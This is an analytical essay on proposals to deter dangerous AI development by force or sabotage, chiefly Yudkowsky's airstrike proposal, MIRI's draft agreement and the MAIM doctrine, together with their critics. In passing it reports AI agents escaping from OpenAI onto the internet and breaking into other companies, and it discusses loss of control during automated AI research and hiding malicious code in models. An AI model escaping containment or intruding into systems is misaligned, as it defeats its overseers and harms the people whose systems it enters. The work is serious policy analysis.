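Yudkowsky published his fullest reply, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He condemned the attack and argued that such violence could not stop AI anyway. He also said he had carefully worded the sentence about airstrikes in his Time essay so that readers would understand, even out of context, that he meant governments protecting "a previously successful ban from disruption". He called the phrase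 "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation.

Yudkowsky is right that those were not his words. The phrase also omits that governments would carry out the strike to enforce a ban, so a reader might picture a private attack, such as a truck bombing. But an airstrike is a bombing in ordinary English, and a paraphrase is fair if it says who would do the bombing and under what conditions.

The claim that Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes is wrong. His essay asked governments to accept a risk that someone else would use nuclear weapons. He sees "absolutely no reason to nuke a noncompliant datacenter", since a conventional missile would do, and he considers the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great achievements of the postwar era.

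In his example, North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data center that nobody can monitor. He says the United States and China should tell it, sincerely, that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down, and that they should attack if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them", but he thinks the strike should go ahead even if it might. Although he never proposed a nuclear attack, the forum critics had correctly understood that he was willing to strike a nuclear-armed country.

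North Korea is also one of the easier cases, because it is weak and has few allies. It would be harder if the United States or China joined the ban and later withdrew. The remaining members would have to threaten a country that could destroy their cities, and they would have lost one of the two powers that made their threats believable.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for having mentioned airstrikes. He argues that governments would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and that critics would have called him naive if he had left out force. He also thinks that vague warnings start wars. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign that it would not fight. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

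These are good reasons for governments to speak plainly, but they apply less well to a magazine essay. Hitler misread messages from a government that could declare war and later did. North Korea can learn from Yudkowsky's essay what one American writer wants the United States to do, but very little about what the United States will do. His plain language did, however, let readers see the violence the policy could involve before they supported it. One online commenter opposed bombing data centers anywhere but sympathized with Yudkowsky for speaking plainly, arguing that people tend not to recognize violence when a government commits it.

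### The book and the draft agreement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which keeps the proposal for airstrikes. The book describes a hypothetical nuclear power that stays outside a ban and starts building a data center. It argues that the other powers should ask that country to stop and, if it refuses, destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatens a nuclear response. Article XII, the treaty clause published with the book, puts this into legal language.

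The institute's staff have also written a much more detailed plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that many, so the ban would cover runs of a size that developers have already completed. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

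The plan is more permissive than the Time essay in some ways. It would let existing AI models keep running and allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But its limit on chips makes the number of possible violators very large. Seventeen H100s would fit in a closet, where no satellite would find them and a missile would be an absurd response. The plan would use intelligence agencies, power-consumption records, inspections and whistleblowers to look for hidden chips.

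Scher and colleagues explain why the coalition could not ignore countries that stayed out. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They hope to attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions if those failed. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join.

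If someone pursued artificial superintelligence (ASI) anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". The description of the agreement compares this to past interventions against violations of arms-control and nonproliferation agreements, but it does not mention airstrikes. A diplomat might find this wording easier to accept, but a government that signed might not learn until a crisis whether its partners meant cyberattacks or missile strikes. The wording is a fair example of the "obscuring language" of politics that Yudkowsky objected to a few months later.

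The institute's agreement nevertheless adds important steps before an attack. The strike passage in the Time essay went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike, while the agreement puts persuasion, trade restrictions and sanctions in between, which would give a wrongly accused country time to prove its innocence. The agreement also starts from a ban that the two leading AI powers have accepted, unlike MAIM, the 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage, which the institute has criticized.

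The justification for force has changed too. In 2023 Yudkowsky ranked human survival above the avoidance of nuclear war without arguing further. That comes close to saying that the rules on force should be set aside. Article XII appeals to self-defense instead, and in 2026 Yudkowsky insisted on force "that has the shape of law". By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, the later justifications threaten the ban on force less. But they are also more useful to a government looking for a legal excuse.

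### A wider audience

For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote mainly for people who already cared about the technical problem of controlling AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky still thought governments were so unlikely to cooperate that the problem needed a technical solution. He later explained his turn to policy by saying "There is just nothing else left". *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity campaign as something the institute had never tried.

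The campaign reached people outside AI safety circles. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the book was an instant bestseller. It won praise from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Whoopi Goldberg, the television host; and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

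The review also listed recent incidents, which the 2023 essay had not. It describes Anthropic's discovery that its Mythos model could hack like a nation-state, and the AI agents that escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI and broke into other companies. The day before the review appeared, Soares (2026) argued for urgent action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the political news site Zeteo. Reporters had laughed at the same prediction three and a half years earlier, but Zeteo's editor introduced the essay and a skeptic's commissioned reply by noting that several AI researchers and executives had just voiced similar fears.

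A reader can accept the book's warning and reject airstrikes, so praise for the book doesn't show support for them. The one hint that Yudkowsky influenced legislation comes from *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he recalls that some politicians asked what he thought of their proposed national ban on new data centers. He answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had any effect. If they did, the politicians accepted his point that a ban has to reach beyond one country, but tried to extend it with export controls instead of threats of force.

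## What does the 2025 sabotage-deterrence proposal say?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released in March 2025, assumes no agreement between rival governments, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them to agree on a ban and then protect it by force. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. They argue that no great power will let another build a superintelligence unopposed, and that fear of sabotage could stop all of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

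Deterrence is one of three parts of the proposed strategy. The other two are keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening American industry, especially chipmaking.

### Why a rival would attack

The argument applies whether or not a country can control the superintelligence it builds. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a post presenting the paper on the web forum LessWrong, Hendrycks wrote that a country endangers every other country if it loses control of the AI and can use the AI against them if it keeps control. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said a superintelligence might find nuclear submarines in the open ocean, track mobile missile launchers or design a missile defense that works. A country whose weapons an enemy can find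 or shoot down can no longer count on retaliating, so it loses the protection of MAD.

The proposal's reasoning gives many more governments a reason to attack than Yudkowsky's argument does. A Chinese general who doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction could still fear an American superintelligence that followed American orders.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", with AI systems designing their own successors. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers suddenly running 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close. People would also supervise very little of the work, so Hendrycks and Khoja think this is a likely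 way to lose control.

A recursion is therefore the clearest trigger for sabotage under MAIM. Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja think disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were building the next generation of AI by themselves. They also report that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on its attractions. If they are right, American companies are already planning the act that would justify an attack on the United States.

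### From spying to missiles

The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly hostile steps. A government would start with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It might then use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run quietly, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. After that, some leaders might "contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", though the paper describes these as "likely unnecessary". In dire circumstances, states might threaten targets unrelated to AI, and the conflict could become a general war.

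International law restrains the lower steps of the escalation ladder much less than it restrains missile strikes. The ladder gives a frightened government several options to try before bombing, but it also makes bombing the next step after a failed cyberattack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. They want states to announce their escalation ladders in advance, which could keep a victim from mistaking a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals should keep discussing their red lines, the acts that would provoke sabotage, though they do not think the lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the US power grid.

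*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to the Cold War idea of "city avoidance", under which the superpowers would aim missiles at each other's military bases rather than their populations. An attacker could cut the power to a remote AI site without blacking out a city's hospitals. This would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order, because a planner who expects few civilian casualties has less to explain to lawyers and the public.

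Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed, and advise against fortifying them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks wants AI companies to keep out terrorists, but he thinks keeping out China's intelligence services would take years and might require firing many of the companies' best researchers, who are Chinese citizens. He would rather follow the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries inspect one another from the air.

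He suggests on-site inspections and tamper-evident cameras. AI inspectors might one day read a rival's code and report only whether it complied. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand such access. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is a realistic way to reach a treaty, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt that nobody can check or enforce.

### Forecast or advice?

The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the strategic position of the AI superpowers. This is partly true, since large AI sites are easy to find and hard to protect, and governments were spying on one another's technology companies long before anyone proposed MAIM. But deterrence also requires a government to hold back because it expects an attack, and in March 2025 there was little sign that any government was doing so. A US congressional commission had recently called for a program modeled on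 the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In March the energy secretary, Chris Wright, did not sound afraid of Chinese sabotage when he declared the country to be "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

Hendrycks was more modest in the interview later that month. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was talking about any of this. The executive summary also describes the world only as "already approaching" a dynamic like MAD. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to have wavered, too, over whether they expected sabotage or threats of it. In the summary he posted on LessWrong, states that fear for their survival "may preventively sabotage" rival projects, while in another version they "may threaten to sabotage"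 them.

In the week of the paper's release, Hendrycks and Schmidt published an op-ed in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations became aware of the possibility. In the next paragraph, they wrote that for this to work, "the U.S. must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation. They also urged the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the United States followed this advice, it would partly fulfill their prediction.

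Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals, while MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, treats it as a proposal. Varun Krovi, head of the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

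A LessWrong moderator who otherwise admired the paper objected that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as "inevitable to happen" while also arguing that they were good ideas. To the moderator, this looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. American officials who read that sabotage is coming might tell their hackers to prepare their own. Chinese officials might notice and do the same, and each side would then have evidence that the paper was right. Hendrycks told an interviewer that he wanted "something lying around" for when people began asking what to do about AI. That is a sensible reason to publish a plan, but inevitable events would happen without one.

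*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten sabotage and that the threats will hold everyone back. Publishing a prediction like this can help it come true, which is not always bad, because deterrence depends on people believing that a threat is real. But the paper could encourage states to make threats that don't hold anyone back, and the same race would then continue with more sabotage.

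Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the paper's critics in September 2025, and much of their reply also answers this objection. They argue that people who complain about MAIM are often really complaining about the race to superintelligence. They say intelligence agencies and cyber commands will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them regardless of what anyone publishes, because that is their job. Without further measures, they argue, this will lead to "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack early and on poor information. Their proposals are meant to make the situation more stable.

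This is a good defense of the inspections and the remote data centers, because someone can predict a danger and recommend protection against it without wanting it to happen. The defense is weaker for the advice to build up American cyberattack forces and announce that the United States will retaliate, because those steps would add to the danger that the other measures are supposed to contain. The reply also changes the claim about MAIM. In March, the proposal described MAIM as something that already existed or would soon become the default. In September, the reply described unstructured preemption as the default and MAIM as something states might achieve if they followed the proposal's advice.

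The reply is also franker about norms than the paper's summary. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. They write that norms "will adapt to strategic realities" and note how absurd MAD would have sounded in 1930. They later write that norms "should shift" toward accepting efforts to disrupt such a project "in the name of self-preservation". Here "should" seems to express both an expectation and a wish.

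Iskander Rehman of RAND, a research organization with close ties to the US military, and his colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the real aggressor is a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence. In Stimmer's terms, self-defense is their frame. If governments accepted this frame, the right of self-defense would extend to sabotaging an unfinished machine.

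The wording makes this stretch look smaller. The paper's abstract says "preventive sabotage", but the later Time op-ed says "preemptive sabotage", and Hendrycks and Khoja call a rival's sole possession of superintelligence an "imminent threat". Most sabotage of this kind would be preventive in the legal sense, so the later wording favors their case, whether or not they chose it for that reason.

### How it differs from the Time essay

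MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) links the new proposal to Yudkowsky's essay because both rely on detecting dangerous AI development and stopping it in time. The essay and the proposal differ on most of the questions a government would need to settle before attacking.

| | Yudkowsky's essay (2023) | MAIM (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may strike | Governments that have joined a worldwide moratorium | Any state that is able to, chiefly the United States and China against each other |
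| On what authority | The moratorium, even against countries that never joined | Each state's own judgment that its survival is at stake |
| At what trigger | A country outside the agreement builds a large GPU cluster | A rival makes a bid for superintelligence, above all through an intelligence recursion |
| With what means | Airstrike | Spying, covert sabotage and cyberattacks, with kinetic strikes as a late resort |
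| For what end | To stop everyone from building superhuman AI | To stop any one state from dominating the rest or losing control of its AI |

MAIM sets a higher bar for attacking than Yudkowsky does. He would bomb a data center under construction, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a rival train large models for years, as long as it did not hand AI research over to AI systems. An intelligence agency can photograph a construction site, but it would have a much harder time learning whether people or AI systems were doing the research inside a data center. MAIM also allows ambiguous red lines, which leaves each government free to decide in the middle of a crisis that its rival has gone too far.

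The difference in authority matters more for the norm against force. Yudkowsky's coalition might be wrong to bomb an outsider, but its members would at least have to agree and give up the same technology. Under MAIM, a frightened government can act alone. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, but the minimal forms need no new treaty. MAIM is fairer in one respect, because each power accepts that it is also a target. The United States could hardly claim a right to sabotage Chinese data centers while denying China the same right against American ones.

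Yudkowsky wanted the ban to last indefinitely, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, leaves open the possibility that humanity will someday choose to attempt a recursion in a controlled setting and without a race. Until then, according to the paper, the United States and China would keep competing in other areas, such as robots, drones and chips.

### A warmer reception

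Reporters laughed in 2023 when the White House press secretary was asked about Yudkowsky's essay. Two years later, the press treated *Superintelligence Strategy* as a serious warning from prominent people. Fortune's headline described Schmidt as sounding the alarm over a "Manhattan Project", and Semafor ran a similar one, *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation called the three authors defense and tech leaders in its headline, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, though none of them held a government post. The Washington Times (2025) reported Hendrycks's comparison with the Cold War but did not mention attacks on data centers.

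Fortune and Semafor also cast the United States as the likely victim, reporting that its rivals might respond with sabotage or even a preemptive strike if it launched a crash program to build superintelligence. That is one of the paper's main arguments, but Hendrycks and Schmidt began their Time op-ed with the opposite case, in which China takes the lead and the United States threatens its data centers. Readers of the news stories would have seen a plea for American restraint and could easily have missed the advice to prepare attacks on China.

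Even commentators who noticed the proposal's mention of strikes reacted calmly. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wrote about MAIM in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. He credited the idea to Schmidt alone and listed "more direct physical assaults on data centers" among the possible forms of sabotage. He had doubts about the nuclear analogy but thought policymakers should consider MAIM seriously.

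The LessWrong discussion suggests why the tone had changed. One participant, who described himself as inside the Washington policy world, could not understand why AI policy people treated any mention of military force as a gaffe. He wrote that in Washington, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force against it. Another participant replied that people had watched Yudkowsky's critics mock him and assumed that anyone else who raised the subject would be mocked too. Some had told this participant that Yudkowsky's mention of force was "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy".

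A third commenter thought the airstrike passage was "not too different" from the escalation ladder at a high level of abstraction. This commenter thought Yudkowsky's mistake was leaving out practical details, such as how governments would track chips or reach an agreement, that persuade officials a writer understands the difficulty. Someone else welcomed cyberwar against AI infrastructure as "a step up in sophistication" from airstrikes on data centers, although the ladder still includes airstrikes. Hendrycks and Khoja are sometimes even vaguer than Yudkowsky, as when they write that other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps" if a rival fortifies its project and ignores all warnings.

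The warmer reception may have come from this vocabulary, the authors' standing, the milder content or the timing, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. One commenter thought Schmidt might have been the most influential voice on AI among the elite of the Biden years, and noted that Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's xAI, which put him close to the Trump administration. The content was milder because missiles came near the end of a long list. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023, and many Americans had concluded from DeepSeek-R1, released two months earlier, that their lead over China was small.

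No official seems to have responded publicly to the paper in its first weeks. Fortune and Semafor both quoted Wright's remark about a new Manhattan Project, but he was not responding to the paper. The most substantial early response came from RAND, whose experts raised both moral and practical objections. According to Semafor, they thought the paper relied on "optimistic assumptions" about how easily a state could find and disable a rival's AI project.

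## Would a published threat of sabotage deter reckless development?

The threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described in *Superintelligence Strategy* succeed only if nobody has to carry them out. If American and Chinese hackers spend the next ten years sabotaging each other's training runs, deterrence has failed, even if this slows AI progress.

For a threat of sabotage to deter a country racing ahead, that country must know which act will bring an attack, and its rival must notice that act in time. The attack must be able to stop the project, and the racing country must believe that its rival would order it. The racing country must also expect to be better off holding back, because a government that expects to be sabotaged or dominated whether or not it holds back has no reason to stop. MIRI assessed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against a similar checklist in April 2025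 and thought it unlikely to deter anyone reliably.

Nuclear deterrence meets most of these conditions. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who fired them, and enough of its own weapons will survive to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven such features and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this test is unfair because MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM interrupts a project before it becomes dangerous. The saboteur therefore needs no surviving arsenal, they argue, and the victim need not know who did it. They are right that repeated training failures are discouraging no matter who causes them. But a government that sabotages an unfinished AI has to predict what the AI will become, rather than respond to something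 that has already happened.

### The arithmetic of a threat

A simple example shows how the conditions affect one another. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a country values building a superintelligence at 100 and would lose 40 in money, chips and time if a rival stopped the project. Giving up the project is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops it, racing is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 100 − 140*p*.

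The country does better to hold back only if *p* exceeds 100/140, or about 71%.

The rival would gain 100 by stopping a real bid for dominance, but it isn't sure that this project is one. Let *q* be its degree of belief, and suppose that a strike has a 50% chance of working. Striking is worthwhile if

*q* × 0.5 × 100 > the cost of striking.

A strike could harm the rival by provoking retaliation, condemnation or a wider war. If the rival's leaders estimate that harm at 30, they will strike when *q* is above 0.6. Suppose they then read several respectable reports recommending sabotage, decide that other governments would tolerate it, and lower their estimate to 20. They will now strike when *q* is above 0.4.

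If the rival lowers its threshold for striking from 60% to 40% confidence that a project is a bid for dominance, its threat becomes more credible, because the racing country can see that it will attack on weaker evidence. Mistakes also become more likely. The additional strikes fall on projects that the rival considers 40% to 60% likely to be bids for dominance, so even if its judgments are accurate on average, about half of those strikes will hit projects that were not.

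An author can have the same effect without discussing the cost of an attack. If an essay persuades the leaders that the danger is worth 150 instead of 100, they will again strike above 0.4, even at a cost of 30. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) saw this as a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining powerful AI to leaders may make a preventive attack more likely, but not explaining it leaves them ignorant.

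The example also shows that a credible threat can fail to deter. Since the strike works only half the time, the racing country faces at most a 50% chance that a single attack will stop it, well below the 71% needed to deter it. It will therefore race even if it is certain that the attack is coming, and the rival will attack anyway.

A rival could try to close this gap by striking twice, which would raise the chance of success to 75% if the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first. But the target would probably have better defenses by then. The rival could instead threaten to do more harm. If the racing country stood to lose more than 100, a 50% chance of failure would be enough to stop it.

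MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a country that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm elsewhere that even success would not be worth it. MIRI doubts that sabotage alone would do much to stop a determined country, and expects that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI. Those threats are more frightening than sabotage and more likely to start a war.

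### Vague triggers

Critics object that countries will cross MAIM's clearest red line, fully automated AI research, gradually rather than on any particular day. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". AI already speeds up AI research, and MIRI expects the speedup to grow smoothly. A developer may also approach the line without meaning to, since a model trained to write better software will usually be better at AI research too. New tools can extend a model's abilities after training in ways its developer did not foresee, and a foreign spy will know less than the developer.

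In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work even when its terms are vague. Many laws require people to behave "reasonably" without saying exactly what that means, and people still obey them. Delaney argues that Russia does not know precisely what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably send more of them if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

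Vagueness may help a threat deter. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that an exact red line lets an opponent safely do anything short of crossing it. Leaders also dislike committing themselves to a specific response, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats.

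Radar operators can see a jet enter NATO airspace, so they only have to decide whether it has gone too far. But a company that has automated 95% of its research looks much the same from outside as one that has automated 80%. A rival government may not know whether anyone has crossed the line, however carefully the two governments have discussed where it lies.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, a country can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This fits poorly with their claim that MAIM works even when nobody can identify the saboteur. If engineers in California think that a bad cooling pump ruined their training run, they won't know that Beijing was warning them.

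MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Inspectors and satellites can see both, and a rival would have years to respond. But the ban would also cover a great deal of harmless AI and delay its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines if countries first agree on ways to inspect one another, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

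### Detection

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the fullest case against relying on detection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold worries about two kinds of error. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

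Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States alone has at least a dozen companies working on leading models, some with several sites. Each country would also have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look less advanced, because a country that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

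The critics also worry that a rival would have too little time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI, for example, thinks a fully automated research program could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years. Even on that timetable, Arnold's frightened government must choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking before it is too late, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first.

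Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would improve detection. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat isn't credible unless the country can already detect what it is threatening to punish. The country could threaten something else instead, such as a rival's ordinary factories, but countries have good reasons to resist blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that the critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. That is probably true of bad intelligence, but the theory can still do harm. When intelligence is poor, more projects fall into the uncertain middle range of *q*, where the perceived drawbacks of an attack decide whether one happens. Making those drawbacks seem smaller does the most damage when governments know the least. The full proposal would offset this with inspections and regular talks, but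 governments could easily adopt the sabotage and postpone the inspections.

Sabotage might also make the uncertainty last longer. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far the others have got. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, delaying every leading project by a year would add a year to the most dangerous period. Brundage would presumably welcome the delay, but he might not support sabotage as a way to achieve it.

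### Recovery after sabotage

Even a well-informed saboteur may not achieve much. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they will often notice interference and can return to an earlier saved copy. Attacks on the hardware have limits too. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and belong to many operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed that chips were being destroyed.

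Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a similar point about missiles in March 2025. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit that many, because the largest training runs depend on relatively few sites. But after losing those sites, the victim would still have its engineers, algorithms and remaining chips, and would have a new reason to hurry.

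According to MIRI, teams playing the United States and China in two war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, often sabotaged each other covertly. AI progress slowed but continued, and MIRI's analyst had not yet seen even missile strikes halt it in a game. A few games among interested volunteers are weak evidence about governments, but the arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose launching a covert cyberattack lowers the rival's own payoff by only 2 and has a 10% chance of working. The attack is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.2, so the rival will attack often, but the racing country will carry on because it faces only a 10% risk.

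Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A country that insists on racing would have to spend money on defenses that it could have spent on research. It might also avoid the most provocative methods, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These would be benefits, especially if safety researchers made good use of the extra time, but slowing a country down achieves much less than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that no country would in practice race at all costs against such resistance, which is what their critics doubt.

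Delaney mentions a form of sabotage that would be harder to repair. China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. American generals might then be afraid to use the model, even if every data center was intact. This could work well against a country that wanted AI for military dominance, but very badly if the danger was losing control of the AI, since secretly corrupting a powerful model might make it harder to control.

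### Hidden and dispersed computing

A country that expects an attack can also move its chips. Wildeford and Delaney think developers may learn to train models across many sites or put data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest sites are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that defending them would take so much time and effort that the country would fall behind. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This describes the present well, but Google DeepMind's experiments with training across distant regions suggest that it may become less accurate.

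In the example, suppose dispersal cuts a strike's chance of working from 50% to 25%. At a cost of 30, the rival will never strike, however sure it is. At a cost of 20, it will strike only when *q* is above 0.8. Dispersal therefore protects reckless projects just as much as it protects harmless ones from mistaken attacks.

A reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that countries might agree to keep their computing centralized so that they stayed vulnerable to one another. But a government willing to sign such an agreement has already more or less decided not to race.

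### Escalation between nuclear powers

Those who threaten sabotage can be deterred too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration warned that the United States might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that warning could cover an attack on an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney think that Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, and that a missile strike on an American data center would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

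Mueller thinks that American nuclear and conventional forces probably deter any large attack on the country's AI industry, which is too extensive for a few small attacks to cripple. China can rely on its own arsenal in the same way. Small attacks are harder to deter, partly because the attacker may hope to avoid being identified. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter it either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own inferior AI program to destroy a better one.

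Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder. Showing resolve gradually would make a threat more believable, but each step gives the victim a chance to retaliate, and nobody can be sure that both sides will stop at the same point.

Delaney estimates the odds of the whole sequence, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give the full sequence about a 25% chance. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but Delaney takes the logic of MAIM seriously and still expects it to fail at some step about three times out of four.

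The motive for an attack may also be weaker than MAIM assumes. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end nuclear deterrence. A country can hide its submarines and mobile launchers, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into an enemy's ports. The enemy could not rehearse a disarming strike under realistic conditions, so no AI could give it much confidence of success. If Fearon is right, winning the race and stopping the winner are both worth less. Reducing both values from 100 to 50 lowers the racing country's threshold from 71% to about 56%, which makes it easier to deter. But at a cost of 30, the rival now has no reason to strike, so it has no credible threat with which to deter the racing country.

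Mueller emphasizes that deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He advises a country that is ahead to avoid overselling AI's military potential to an insecure rival. But he concedes that the US government has little influence over this, because AI companies attract investors by overselling AI.

Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, have examined the danger of war more directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents their framework of the pressures that lead to preventive attacks. They applied it to three scenarios, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Preventive attacks appeared relatively more likely when a country was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it was trying to prevent one. This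 fits poorly with MAIM, in which the typical saboteur is a country afraid of falling behind. If sabotage became acceptable, the leading country could use the same justification to keep everyone else behind.

### What a country gets for holding back

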